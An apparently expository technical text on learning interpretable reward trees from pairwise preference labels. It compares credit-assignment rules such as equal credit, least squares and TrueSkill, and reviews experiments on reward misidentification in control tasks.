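Only leaves that mix trajectories with different estimates cause shrinkage. If each leaf held steps from only one trajectory, each trajectory's predicted return would depend only on its own estimate and would equal it. Such a tree would be very large and would have memorised the data. A tree small enough for people to read has to mix more trajectories in each leaf, so it tends to shrink the gaps more.

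The bound also covers trajectories the learner has never seen. Every leaf reward lies between the lowest and highest share per step, so no new trajectory of the same length can have a predicted return above the highest return estimate in the data. The agent may still find behaviour whose return the tree overestimates, but only up to that limit.

In a tree with two leaves, the shrinkage doesn't change the order of trajectories of equal length. The gap between two such trajectories' returns is the difference in their near counts multiplied by $r_{\text{near}} - r_{\text{far}}$, so a smaller difference between the leaf rewards scales down every gap by the same factor. With three or more leaves, gaps can shrink by different amounts, and some can change sign, which reverses the order of the two trajectories.

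### The spread within a leaf

Bewley and Lecue also calculate a variance for each leaf, which is the average squared difference between the shares in the leaf and its reward:

$$v_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\left(g^i/T - r_l\right)^2}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

In the example, the near leaf has a variance of 0.011 and the far leaf 0.024. The far leaf is more mixed because it contains steps from all three trajectories.

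These variances supply the spread that Case V left out. In the full version of Thurstone's model, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_l (n_{il}-n_{jl})\, r_l}{\sqrt{\sum_l (n_{il}-n_{jl})^2\, v_l}}\right).$$

The counts are squared in the denominator because the model treats the uncertainty as part of the leaf reward. If a leaf's reward is too high, it is too high for every step in that leaf, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

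For A and B, the numerator is 0.220 and the denominator is 0.188, so the model gives A an 88% chance of winning, close to the label's strength of 0.9. Under Case V, which fixes the spread at 1, the same gap would give A only a 59% chance. Equal credit shrinks the predicted gap, but the full model undoes most of that shrinkage here by dividing by a spread that is also small. The other two pairs also come out at 88%, because in a two-leaf tree a larger difference in counts raises the numerator and denominator in the same proportion.

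The variances have another use, which is choosing the next pairs to show to the judge. Bewley and Lecue give each trajectory an optimistic score, its predicted return plus two standard deviations:

$$u^i = \hat G^i + 2\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_l n_{il}^2\, v_l}.$$

For each permitted pair, the method adds the two trajectories' scores and subtracts the smallest such sum among all permitted pairs. It then draws pairs with probabilities proportional to the results. Since the score needs only leaf counts, the method can calculate it for trajectories that nobody has judged yet.

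Bewley and Lecue give three reasons for this optimism. First, labels should be most useful where the estimates are uncertain. Second, the judge will soon see any trajectory that the tree overrates and can correct the error. Third, more of the comparisons will involve promising behaviour. The learned reward will then distinguish good from very good instead of bad from very bad, so the agent still has an incentive to improve once it is mediocre.

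In the example, the scores of A, B and C are 0.99, 0.82 and 0.88. C scores higher than B, even though C's predicted return is much lower, because C spent all its time in the more mixed leaf.

The first reason is weaker than the other two, because $v_l$ measures how badly a single reward describes the trajectories that pass through a leaf, not how little is known about the leaf. A leaf that only one trajectory has visited has a variance of zero, since all its steps carry the same share, so the score treats it as perfectly certain. A leaf with steps from hundreds of good and bad trajectories keeps a high variance however many labels the judge adds. A measure of uncertainty about the average would have to account for the number of trajectories that contribute to it.

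Bewley and colleagues later chose the pairs at random instead of using active querying. They call this simpler strategy satisfactory but do not report comparing it with the optimistic scores.

### Fitting all leaf rewards together

Before settling on equal credit, Bewley and Lecue looked for the leaf rewards whose predicted returns come closest to the return estimates, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_l n_{il}\, r_l - g^i\Big)^2.$$

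This is a second least-squares problem, after the one that produced the estimates. In the example, its solution is 0.320 for near and −0.229 for far, which gives predicted returns of 0.732, 0.183 and −0.915. The fit is much closer than under equal credit. C's predicted return is slightly below its estimate, which could never happen if the prediction were an average of the estimates.

They rejected the method for two reasons. First, it gave extremely high or low rewards to leaves that only especially good or bad trajectories visited, even if the visit lasted a single step, and rewards near zero to many other leaves.

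Suppose that only one trajectory in the data enters a certain leaf, for one step out of 200. That leaf's reward appears in only one of the squared terms, and the minimisation can reduce this term to zero by setting the reward to the trajectory's return minus the other leaves' contributions. If that difference is 2, the leaf reward is 2, and an agent that stayed in the leaf for a whole episode would have a predicted return of 400. Under equal credit, a trajectory with a return estimate of 2 would give the leaf a reward of 0.01, and the predicted return for staying there for 200 steps would be 2.

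The other reason was speed. Joint least squares solves for all the leaf rewards at once, so each candidate split requires a new solution for the whole tree. Bewley and Lecue could no longer use the fast regression-tree software and found that the replacement took far more computation. They describe both problems but publish no measurements of either.

The objection about extreme rewards applies to least squares without a penalty on large rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees the total reward of each episode but not the reward of each step. They use the same regression on visit counts, with state-action pairs in place of leaves, and add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared rewards. With this penalty, the leaf visited once receives $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the unexplained return if the other rewards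 stay fixed. One of their algorithms sets $\lambda$ to the number of steps in an episode. With 200 steps, the leaf would receive 1/201 of the unexplained return, almost the same fraction as under equal credit.

The table adds this penalised version to the example, with $\lambda$ = 4 because the trajectories have four steps.

| Method | Near | Far | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
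| Return estimates, before any tree | | | 0.854 | 0 | −0.854 |
| Equal credit | 0.128 | −0.092 | 0.293 | 0.073 | −0.366 |
| Penalised least squares | 0.218 | −0.164 | 0.491 | 0.109 | −0.654 |
| Joint least squares | 0.320 | −0.229 | 0.732 | 0.183 | −0.915 |

Efroni and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the penalised estimate, whereas equal credit has no such bound. With high probability, the estimated rewards are close to the true ones in every direction the data cover, where a direction is a way of trading steps in one place for steps in another. The proof assumes that each total equals the sum of the true rewards plus an independent random error. Return estimates from preferences don't meet this condition, because their unit and zero point are arbitrary and a single wrong label can shift many of them together. The bound therefore supports penalised least squares in principle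 but doesn't guarantee anything for a reward tree.

### TrueSkill and logistic regression

Both rules so far start from the return estimates. Bewley and Lecue also tried TrueSkill, which works directly from the preference labels. Microsoft developed this rating system to estimate players' skills from the results of team matches. Bewley and Lecue treated each leaf as a player, its reward as the player's skill, each trajectory as a team, and each preference label as the result of a match. TrueSkill allows for players who take part in only some of a match, so they could set a leaf's playing time to the fraction of time that the trajectory spent in it.

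On a fixed tree, TrueSkill produced robust and highly plausible rewards. But splitting a leaf replaces one player with two in every team that included it, which required running TrueSkill again from the beginning. Each candidate threshold needed its own run, which took on the order of seconds. At one second each, the roughly 120,000 candidates for the first test in the later aircraft experiments would take about 33 hours.

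Logistic regression is a simpler way to do the same job on a fixed tree. If the value of a trajectory is its predicted return, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\sum_l (n_{il}-n_{jl})\, r_l\right)}.$$

The inputs are the differences in leaf counts between the two trajectories, and the coefficients are the leaf rewards. Every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can fit the rewards reliably.

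Perfectly consistent labels are still a problem, however. In the example, all three labels favour the trajectory with more near steps, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two rewards grows. A penalty on large rewards would keep the gap finite, and so would one contrary label. If the judge also prefers C to A, the likelihood is highest at a gap of about 0.27. Joint least squares applied to the Bradley-Terry return estimates for these four labels gives almost the same gap, while equal credit gives 0.11.

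TrueSkill on a fixed tree comes close to logistic regression, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, but Bewley and Lecue do not list logistic regression itself among the alternatives they tried. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes logistic regression for linear rewards, fitting them to preferences between trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model. A tree with fixed tests is a linear reward if each feature records whether a step is in a particular leaf. For labels without noise, the paper instead describes a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. On a fixed tree, each label would constrain the preferred trajectory to have the higher predicted return. Kalra and Brown also fit the rewards of a tree with a Bradley-Terry loss, but they train soft tests at the same time.

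The objection about speed applies only while the tree is being grown. A learner could use equal credit while it adds and removes tests, then refit the finished tree's leaf rewards once, with TrueSkill or penalised logistic regression. With about 20 leaves and 1,000 labels, the refit would take very little time, and it would not change the tests or the number of leaves. The only drawback is that readers could no longer understand each reward as a simple average. The good results with TrueSkill on fixed trees suggest that the refit is worth trying.

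### One step at food and nine in a corridor

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor for nine steps and reaches food on the tenth, and the trajectory has a return estimate of 1. One leaf covers the corridor and another covers the food. If all the data look like this, any pair of rewards with $r_{\text{food}} + 9r_{\text{corridor}} = 1$ fits perfectly. A reward of 1 for the food and 0 for the corridor is probably what the judge meant, but it fits the labels no better than the other solutions.

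Equal credit pays 0.1 for every step in either place. An agent trained on these rewards has no reason to leave the corridor.

Least squares has no unique solution here. A pseudo-inverse gives the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards, which assigns 0.012 to food and 0.110 to each corridor step. The corridor gets the larger reward because it has nine steps, so raising its reward increases the predicted return nine times as much as raising the food reward by the same amount. An agent trained on these rewards would avoid the food. Both results are examples of causal confusion, which also appeared in Bewley and Lecue's experiments with people.

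If we add a trajectory that spends all ten steps in the corridor and has a return estimate of 0, least squares gives the right answer, 1 for food and 0 for the corridor. Equal credit still assigns 0.1 to food and lowers the corridor only to 0.047, because nine of the nineteen corridor steps belong to the successful trajectory. This error is a bias of the rule, so a larger sample with the two trajectories in equal numbers wouldn't remove it.

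The agent now prefers food to the corridor, but equal credit can still get other preferences wrong. Suppose a third trajectory spends ten steps in a field and has a return estimate of 0.4. The field leaf receives 0.04 per step, less than the corridor's 0.047. The tree therefore predicts a return of 0.40 for ten steps in the field and 0.47 for ten steps in the corridor, although the return estimates imply that the field is much better. Least squares fits all three returns exactly. So the choice of rule can determine which of two trajectories the tree ranks higher, even when the tests are right and the return estimates contain no errors.

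### Methods between the two

Equal credit and least squares are the two ends of a single family of methods. Both address return decomposition, the general problem of turning an episode's total reward into a reward for each step. The standard least-squares method adds up the predicted rewards of an entire trajectory each time it computes the error, which is slow for long episodes. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) replaces the full sum with an estimate from a random subset of the steps.

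If the subset contains $k$ of the $T$ steps, multiplying its sum by $T/k$ gives an unbiased estimate of the predicted return. With $k = T$ the method is ordinary least squares. With $k = 1$, the squared error for a randomly chosen step that falls in leaf $l$ is

$$\left(g^i - T\, r_l\right)^2 = T^2\left(\frac{g^i}{T} - r_l\right)^2,$$

which is the error of the regression tree multiplied by a constant. Minimising it gives equal credit. For sizes in between, random sampling acts as a penalty on rewards that vary within a trajectory, since a small sample estimates the total badly when some steps pay much more than others. In the example with food and a corridor, before the field is added, the expected loss has these solutions:

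| Steps sampled from each ten-step trajectory | Food | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal credit) | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| 10 (least squares) | 1.000 | 0.000 |

An intermediate sample size might give a tree less biased rewards without the extreme values of plain least squares. But any sample of two or more steps can include steps from different leaves, which makes the leaf rewards depend on each other again and removes the speed advantage while the tree grows.

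Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) arrived at equal credit independently in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, which addresses reinforcement learning tasks where the environment gives a reward only after a long delay. They changed the agent's objective so that each trajectory is judged by the returns of other trajectories that cross it. The new objective is equivalent to an ordinary one in which the reward for each state-action pair is the average return of all trajectories that include it. They interpret this as dividing each trajectory's return equally among its steps and call it a "non-committal" assignment of credit.

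Their average counts each trajectory once, however often it visits the same place, whereas a reward tree counts every timestep. If the estimates for A, B and C are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0, counting trajectories gives 0.75 for near and 0.5 for far, while counting timesteps gives 0.8 and 0.29. Counting timesteps lowers the far leaf's value because C spent four steps there and A only one. The difference matters more for a tree, where a trajectory can stay in one large leaf for a long time, than for individual state-action pairs in a continuous environment, which an agent hardly ever repeats exactly.

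Gangwani and colleagues tested the idea on a 50-by-50 grid, in which the agent was told its distance from the goal only at the end of each 150-step episode. Over 15,000 episodes, sensible rewards emerged along the diagonal path from start to goal, and the agent learned better than with the original delayed reward. The rewards remained inaccurate in two corners of the grid, which the agent didn't need to visit.

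The experiment shows that equal credit can be good enough when the agent keeps producing new trajectories with the current rewards. If the agent starts to linger somewhere useless, the poor returns of those episodes lower the average return for that place. This correction doesn't happen with a fixed set of recordings. The comparison also favours equal credit because the returns came directly from the environment and the rewards could differ for every square and action, whereas a reward tree has only estimated returns and a few large leaves.

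All these methods assume that the reward of a step depends on that step alone. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) drops this assumption, so the reward may also depend on what happened earlier, which is what "non-Markovian" means here. In multiple-instance learning, a label belongs to a bag of items, in this case a trajectory, and the learner has to work out how the items contributed to the label. For example, a judge might value food only if the agent picked up a key first. A reward tree can express this only if one of its features records whether the agent has the key.

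### Why all rewards have the same sign

The example has one positive and one negative leaf reward. This can't happen in the later papers, because Bewley and colleagues shift the return estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is zero. All the shares, and therefore their averages, then have the same sign. With the rescaled estimates of 9.8, 4.9 and 0 for A, B and C, equal credit gives the near leaf a reward of 1.96 and the far leaf 0.70. The far leaf's reward is now positive although it is the worse place to be, but what matters is that its reward is lower than the near leaf's.

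In their 2022 paper, Bewley and colleagues give all rewards the same sign for two reasons, one of which is to prevent perverse incentives in tasks where the agent's behaviour can end the episode. The agent gains by prolonging the episode when every step's reward is positive and by finishing early when every step's reward is negative. They use negative rewards for the aircraft landing task, where an early end generally means success, and positive rewards for the two tasks of fixed length.

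Their other reason is readability. Giving all the leaf rewards the same sign spares readers the awkward mental arithmetic of weighing a larger penalty in one leaf against a smaller bonus in another. They stress that their preference for positive rewards in the fixed-length tasks is anecdotal and would need a proper study with readers. The 2023 aircraft paper mentions only readability.

Bewley and colleagues also claim that the sign does not affect how well a tree reproduces preferences, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. This is correct for trajectories of equal length, because the constant raises every predicted return by the same amount.

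It is not correct when lengths differ. Suppose a tree has a single leaf and there are two trajectories, one of 10 steps and one of 20, and the judge prefers the longer one. The average length is 15, so the two estimates must have a standard deviation of 15, which puts them 30 apart.

| Constraint | Estimate, 10 steps | Estimate, 20 steps | Leaf reward | Predicted return, 10 steps | Predicted return, 20 steps |
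|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate is zero | 0 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest estimate is zero | −30 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −20 |

The tree's prediction depends only on the sign of the rewards, not on the label. When the judge prefers the longer trajectory, the prediction is correct if the rewards are positive and wrong if they are negative. The results are reversed when the judge prefers the shorter trajectory.

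The argument about utilities fails here because the shift applies to whole trajectories, but the tree applies it to individual steps, so longer trajectories accumulate more of it. In a larger tree, the leaf rewards also depend on the labels, so the sign of the shift rarely determines the result alone, but a positive shift still favours long trajectories and a negative one favours short ones.

Among the aircraft tasks, this affects only landing, where an episode ends when the aircraft passes the target point or after 25 steps. There the negative sign favours shorter approaches before the judge has compared any trajectories. A pilot may well want this, but it is an assumption the designers put into the reward, and it can change the 0-1 loss used to choose splits in the later papers.

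## The first experiments, with oracles and with people

Bewley and Lecue released their experiments in December 2021 and presented them at the AAMAS conference in May 2022. The experiments were the first to test Case V return estimates combined with leaf rewards from equal credit. The researchers trained agents on the learned trees and measured how much of the true reward the agents earned.

### Four tasks and about 600 labels

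All four tasks run in simulation. Pendulum and LunarLander are standard benchmarks, and Bewley and Lecue built FoodLava and RoboCar themselves.

| Task | What the agent should do | State features | Steps per run | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright and hold it there | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| LunarLander | Land a craft gently on a pad | 8 | 300 | 200 |
| FoodLava | Leave a lava region and go around two walls to food | 2 | 200 | 400 |
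| RoboCar | Drive around four obstacles to a goal that moves between runs | 9 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each task has a hand-written reward, which is used as the true reward in the experiments. FoodLava's reward is 1 for each step in the food region (where both coordinates are at least 8), −1 for each step in the lava and 0 elsewhere. A tree with four leaves could reproduce it exactly. LunarLander's reward is mostly for improvement since the previous step, which a tree can only approximate if its input is one step at a time.

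For the offline experiments, which use a fixed set of recordings, Bewley and Lecue trained a pilot agent on the true reward and kept every run from its training. A judge compared pairs of these runs, and the procedure built a tree from the labels. Five new agents then trained on this same tree, so the differences between them reflect chance in reinforcement learning but not in learning the reward.

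The budget was about 600 labels per task, or roughly an hour of one person's time. Each tree could grow to 100 leaves before pruning, which applied a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this penalty, but Bewley and Lecue used the same value everywhere to avoid picking a favourable one for each task.

### Labels from an oracle

With 600 oracle labels, the new agents matched the pilot in Pendulum and RoboCar and ended slightly below it in LunarLander and FoodLava. FoodLava's tree had nine leaves, arranged much like the maze, but one high-reward leaf extended too far below the food, so some agents stopped just short of the food. Equal credit makes this error likely because runs that end in the food often cross the area next to it first.

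In the online experiments, the judge compared the new agent's own runs while it was training. After every ten runs, the judge gave a batch of labels, and the procedure updated the tree. After 100 runs, or 200 in RoboCar, Bewley and Lecue fixed the tree and let the agent continue training.

At a constant rate of labelling, early runs would collect more labels than late ones because they are available for longer. The batches therefore grow. If $K$ is the total number of labels, $n$ the number of runs before the tree is fixed and $f$ the number of runs per batch, batch $b$ contains

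$$k_b = K\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{n(n-1)}$$

labels, rounded to a whole number. In RoboCar the first batch had one label and the last had 59. Compared with the offline agents, the online agents finished slightly better in Pendulum and FoodLava and slightly worse in the other two tasks.

Bewley and Lecue chose one of the five online FoodLava runs at random and published its tree. The leaf with the highest reward starts at a horizontal position of 7.95 and a vertical position of 8.06, close to the true boundaries, which are both 8. The procedure found this leaf by correcting an earlier split. Between the eighth and tenth batches, it split a leaf, merged the halves and split the merged leaf again at a different threshold.

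The rewards are less accurate than the boundaries. Seven of the nine leaves divide up the strip to the right of 7.95:

| Vertical position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.22 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 2.22 to 4.33 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 4.33 to 5.997 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 5.997 to 6.00 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 6.00 to 7.49 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 7.49 to 8.06 | 0 below 8, then 1 | 0.85 |
| 8.06 and above | 1 | 1.10 |

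The scale of the learned reward is arbitrary, but its pattern is wrong on any scale. The true reward jumps once, at the edge of the food, whereas the learned reward rises almost steadily towards it. Equal credit would produce this gradual rise if runs that got close to the food usually went on to reach it. The rise may help an agent find the food, but it weakens the incentive to enter it. Moving into the food from just below gains only 0.25, which is 12% of the difference between the lowest and highest rewards in the strip.

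The agent learned to take that step. It spent more and more of its time in the food, and by about episode 250 it was solving the maze quickly and consistently, with occasional failures.

### Labels from 62 people

Bewley and Lecue then recruited 62 people through research groups and personal contacts. Each person rated ten pairs of runs per task, which gave 620 labels for each task. The runs were the same pilot recordings that the oracle had judged. The participants had no information about the true rewards and relied on their own understanding of what the agent should do.

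Agents trained on the survey trees did almost as well as those trained on oracle labels in Pendulum and LunarLander. The Pendulum tree had seven leaves and gave high rewards when the pole was upright and moving slowly. The LunarLander tree gave high rewards in a column above the landing pad. In FoodLava and RoboCar, the agents failed to learn what people wanted. The participants had ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted where the method would succeed.

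The Pendulum ratings also provide a check on Case V, which treats the strength of a rating as a distance. Ratings generally agreed with the true returns, regardless of the participant's expertise, but the agreement was only slightly clearer for stronger ratings. Yet Case V gives the strongest rating a gap more than six times as large as the gap for the weakest rating that expresses a preference. The results therefore support the direction of people's ratings better than the distances the method infers from them.

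One possible reason for the two failures is that the labels were spread more thinly. Every task had 620 labels, but the number of recordings varied. If the pairs were drawn as the procedure describes, the expected coverage was roughly as follows, counting each label once for each of its two runs:

| Task | Recorded runs | Runs with a label | Labels per labelled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and LunarLander | 200 | 190 | 6.5 |
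| FoodLava | 400 | 315 | 3.9 |
| RoboCar | 1,000 | 460 | 2.7 |

The failures occurred in the two tasks with the sparsest labels, where a mistaken answer is harder to correct. Sparse labels don't fully explain the failures, though, because RoboCar agents trained with only 600 oracle labels for the same recordings matched the pilot.

The oracle had two advantages over the participants. It never contradicted the true reward, and the procedure updated the tree after every 60 labels, which let it direct later comparisons towards promising or uncertain runs. The week-long internet survey had no updates, so its pairs were random. Bewley and Lecue think updates would probably have improved its results. The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from people's judgements and how much from the choice of pairs.

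### Rewarding a third of the maze

In the survey's FoodLava tree, one leaf with a large positive reward covered the whole upper third of the maze. Agents learned to get past the lava and most of the walls, but then had no incentive to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suspect causal confusion, which means rewarding something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. Most recorded runs that reached the upper third went on to the food, so being there correlated with success even though it wasn't the goal.

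Few of the recorded runs reached the upper third but stayed away from the food. Such runs would have been the most direct evidence that the area itself was worth nothing. Equal credit then discarded some of the remaining evidence.

For example, suppose two runs each spend 100 steps elsewhere in the maze before entering the upper third. The first then takes 10 steps to reach the food and stays there for 90. The second takes 40 and stays for 60. Ignoring the lava, their true returns are 90 and 60. Equal credit divides each return by the run's 200 steps, so each step gets 0.45 in the first run and 0.30 in the second. Averaging these shares over the steps in each region gives a reward of 0.39 for the food and 0.33 for the rest of the upper third. A split at the edge of the food would reduce the squared error very little, so the tree-growing algorithm is unlikely to choose it. Least squares, with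 a reward of zero outside the upper third, would recover the true values of 1 for the food and 0 for the rest.

Differences in arrival time can reveal the food's value even when every run reaches it, but only if the labels reflect those differences. The oracle counts exactly how many steps the sprite spends in the food, whereas a person may care mainly about whether it got there. This could explain why the oracle's tree came much closer to the truth than the person's, even though both used the same recordings and the same rule for assigning credit.

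### Rewarding a car for facing away from its goal

The survey's RoboCar tree had eight leaves, and Bewley and Lecue give the reward and standard deviation of each. Here $y$ is the car's sideways position, which starts at 0. The bearing is 0 when the car faces the goal and about 3.14 or −3.14 when it faces directly away.

| Distance to goal | Position $y$ | Bearing | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
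| Below 1.16 | Any | Any | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | Any | Any | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 5.84 or more | Below −1.64 | Any | −0.46 | 0.41 |
| 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | Any | −0.57 | 0.31 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | Below −2.15 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −2.15 to −0.68 | −0.41 | 0.48 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −0.68 to 2.18 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 2.18 or more | 0.25 | 0.49 |

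The first two rows make sense, since the car should get close to the goal. The others apply when the car is far from the goal. They penalise it for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting line and reward it for facing away from the goal while inside the corridor.

Both faults come from how the pilot's runs were produced. The car always starts facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach. In most successful runs, the car therefore drove straight ahead and stayed in the corridor, which made leaving it look bad.

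The bearing rule came from how equal credit treated detours and failures. Many successful runs first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, and equal credit gave the steps in that detour the same share of the return as the arrival. Many failed runs drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many steps. Because every stuck step counted, one long failure could add a hundred or more low shares to the leaves for facing the goal.

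The tree could have penalised collisions directly by testing for contact with an obstacle, but it never used that available feature. Bewley and Lecue don't know why, though they suggest that participants may not have penalised collisions consistently. They also have no explanation for the split at −0.68 except chance.

The rewards show why agents trained on this tree sometimes ignored the goal. In one episode near the end of training, the car spent 104 steps at the goal, 39 near it and 57 on the way, and earned a total learned reward of about 63. In another, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it for all 200 steps and still earned about 51. Both episodes were among the agent's best 10% by learned reward.

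Changing from the second behaviour to the first reduces the car's reward before increasing it. If the car has to spend 30 steps on the worse side of the corridor to reach a goal behind it, it loses about 25 in reward compared with staying where it is, and needs about 68 steps at the goal to recover the loss. In the run that Bewley and Lecue examined, the agent learned by episode 50 to avoid the penalties outside the corridor, but it never fully prioritised reaching the goal.

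The standard deviations are a partial sign of causal confusion. In both leaves that reward facing away, the standard deviation is larger than the reward, because these leaves mix steps from good and bad runs. At the goal, it is about a quarter of the reward. But the leaf with the heaviest penalty for leaving the corridor has the second-lowest standard deviation in the tree, so a low value doesn't rule out causal confusion.

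### Fixing the reward too early

In the online experiment with a person, one author judged all the runs. This took so much work that Bewley and Lecue tried only FoodLava and LunarLander. They first fixed the tree after 100 episodes, as they had with the oracle. The agents quickly earned high learned rewards, but once the tree was fixed, their true returns gradually fell.

The leaf with the highest reward in FoodLava extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short of the food. The LunarLander tree gave high rewards for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent descended too fast and crashed. A tree can guide an unskilled agent well enough and still fail to distinguish a landing from a crash. An agent starts to exploit such a flaw only when it becomes skilled, and by that point in these experiments the judge could no longer respond.

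In a second run of each task, Bewley and Lecue kept the budget at 600 labels but spread them over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. By episode 100 the judge had given only 67 labels in FoodLava and 167 in LunarLander, leaving most of the budget for later behaviour. The best FoodLava leaf now lay entirely inside the food. The LunarLander tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the agent learned to slow down as it approached the ground. In both tasks the true returns almost matched the pilot's.

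Each run now appeared in fewer comparisons (about four instead of twelve in FoodLava), so its return estimate was based on less data. The results still improved, which suggests that covering the agent's later behaviour matters more than ranking its early behaviour precisely.

However, the evidence for this is weak. Each setting was run only once, and the judge was an author who had seen the first attempt fail. The LunarLander agent trained for only ten episodes after the tree was fixed, compared with 100 in the first run. The lack of a decline over those ten episodes is little evidence that the new reward would have held up under longer training.

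### The same confusion in neural rewards

Bewley and Lecue compared their agents with the pilot and with each other, but not with agents trained on a neural reward network. Their results show that trees can work on small tasks with no more than nine state features. They don't show how much the tree structure reduces performance, or whether it causes the confusion.

Later work with neural rewards shows that causal confusion can occur without trees or equal credit. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks directly on preferences between trajectories using the Bradley-Terry model. They used 52,326 error-free labels for each of three tasks, more than eighty times as many as Bewley and Lecue. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and in the other two tasks a robot feeds a person or scratches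 an itch.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

These poor policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the good policies trained on the true reward, so the problem was the rewards, not the agents' training. In almost all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them. As in FoodLava, the recordings had too few examples of the behaviour that would have exposed the mistake.

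In Reacher, the network had picked up a slight correlation between speed and reward, and the arm learned to spin faster than it ever had in the recordings. A reward tree limits this kind of failure, since a leaf gives the same reward however fast the arm spins. This doesn't help when a leaf for ordinary behaviour has too high a reward, as in RoboCar.

Tien and colleagues also tested Bewley and Lecue's proposed remedy of collecting labels online. In a preliminary experiment, they repeatedly took ten runs from the latest agent, labelled every comparison among these runs and with the older ones, and continued training. After 50 rounds, the networks still predicted preferences well and the agents still performed badly. Online labelling fixed the problem in FoodLava and LunarLander, but these results don't show that it works in general.

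Choosing the comparisons more carefully may help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water becomes calm whenever the agent stops, at the goal or elsewhere, so a learner can mistake calm water for the goal. Their method picks the run expected to be most informative about the reward and uses comparisons to place it in a complete ranking of the runs seen so far.

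In a task with lava, this raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer of the five repetitions learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, and they kept label noise low.

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for a simulated robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. A standard Bradley-Terry model predicted 98% of preferences correctly on similar pairs but only 54% when the colours were swapped.

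Hwang and colleagues then added the reason "the cube is larger" to each label. Their method separates the part of a trajectory's representation that matches the stated reason from the rest, and trains only the matching part to explain the preference. They also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue. Accuracy with swapped colours rose to 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons. A program wrote both the labels and the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle vague or mistaken reasons from people.

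Reward models for chatbots have a similar problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives an answer's length and style as examples of features that can affect the learned reward without affecting the true one.

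## Growing the tree to predict preferences

Bewley and Lecue grew their trees to fit the return estimates, but the judges' labels record only which of two runs was better. A tree can fit the estimates fairly well and still get labels wrong, or reproduce every label without matching the estimates. In October 2022, Bewley and colleagues introduced a way of choosing tests that directly counts the labels the tree gets wrong. They compared trees grown this way with the earlier kind and with neural networks on three flying tasks.

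### From squared error to wrong labels

The variance criterion picks the split that most reduces the squared error between the leaf rewards and the steps' shares of the return estimates. It is very fast, but Bewley and colleagues describe it as "only loosely aligned" with reproducing the preferences. Their alternative is the 0-1 loss,

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left[\hat G^j \le \hat G^i\right],$$

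where each pair $(i,j)$ stands for a label that prefers $j$ to $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A tie between two predicted returns counts as an error.

One growth step works as follows:

1. List the candidate splits. For every leaf and every feature, the thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values in the recordings.
2. For each candidate, divide the leaf and give each of the two new leaves a reward by equal credit. All other leaves keep their rewards.
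3. Recalculate the predicted return of every trajectory that visits the divided leaf.
4. Count the labels that the enlarged tree gets wrong, and keep the candidate with the lowest count.

Growth stops when no single split lowers the count or when the tree has 100 leaves.

In the example with trajectories A, B and C, the tree starts as a single leaf. Every trajectory spends four steps there, so all three predicted returns are equal and all three labels count as wrong. The recordings contain eight different distances, which gives seven candidate thresholds. The table uses the Case V return estimates.

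| Threshold | Steps of A, B, C below it | Squared error | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | | 0.365 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.315 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.255 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.284 | 0 |
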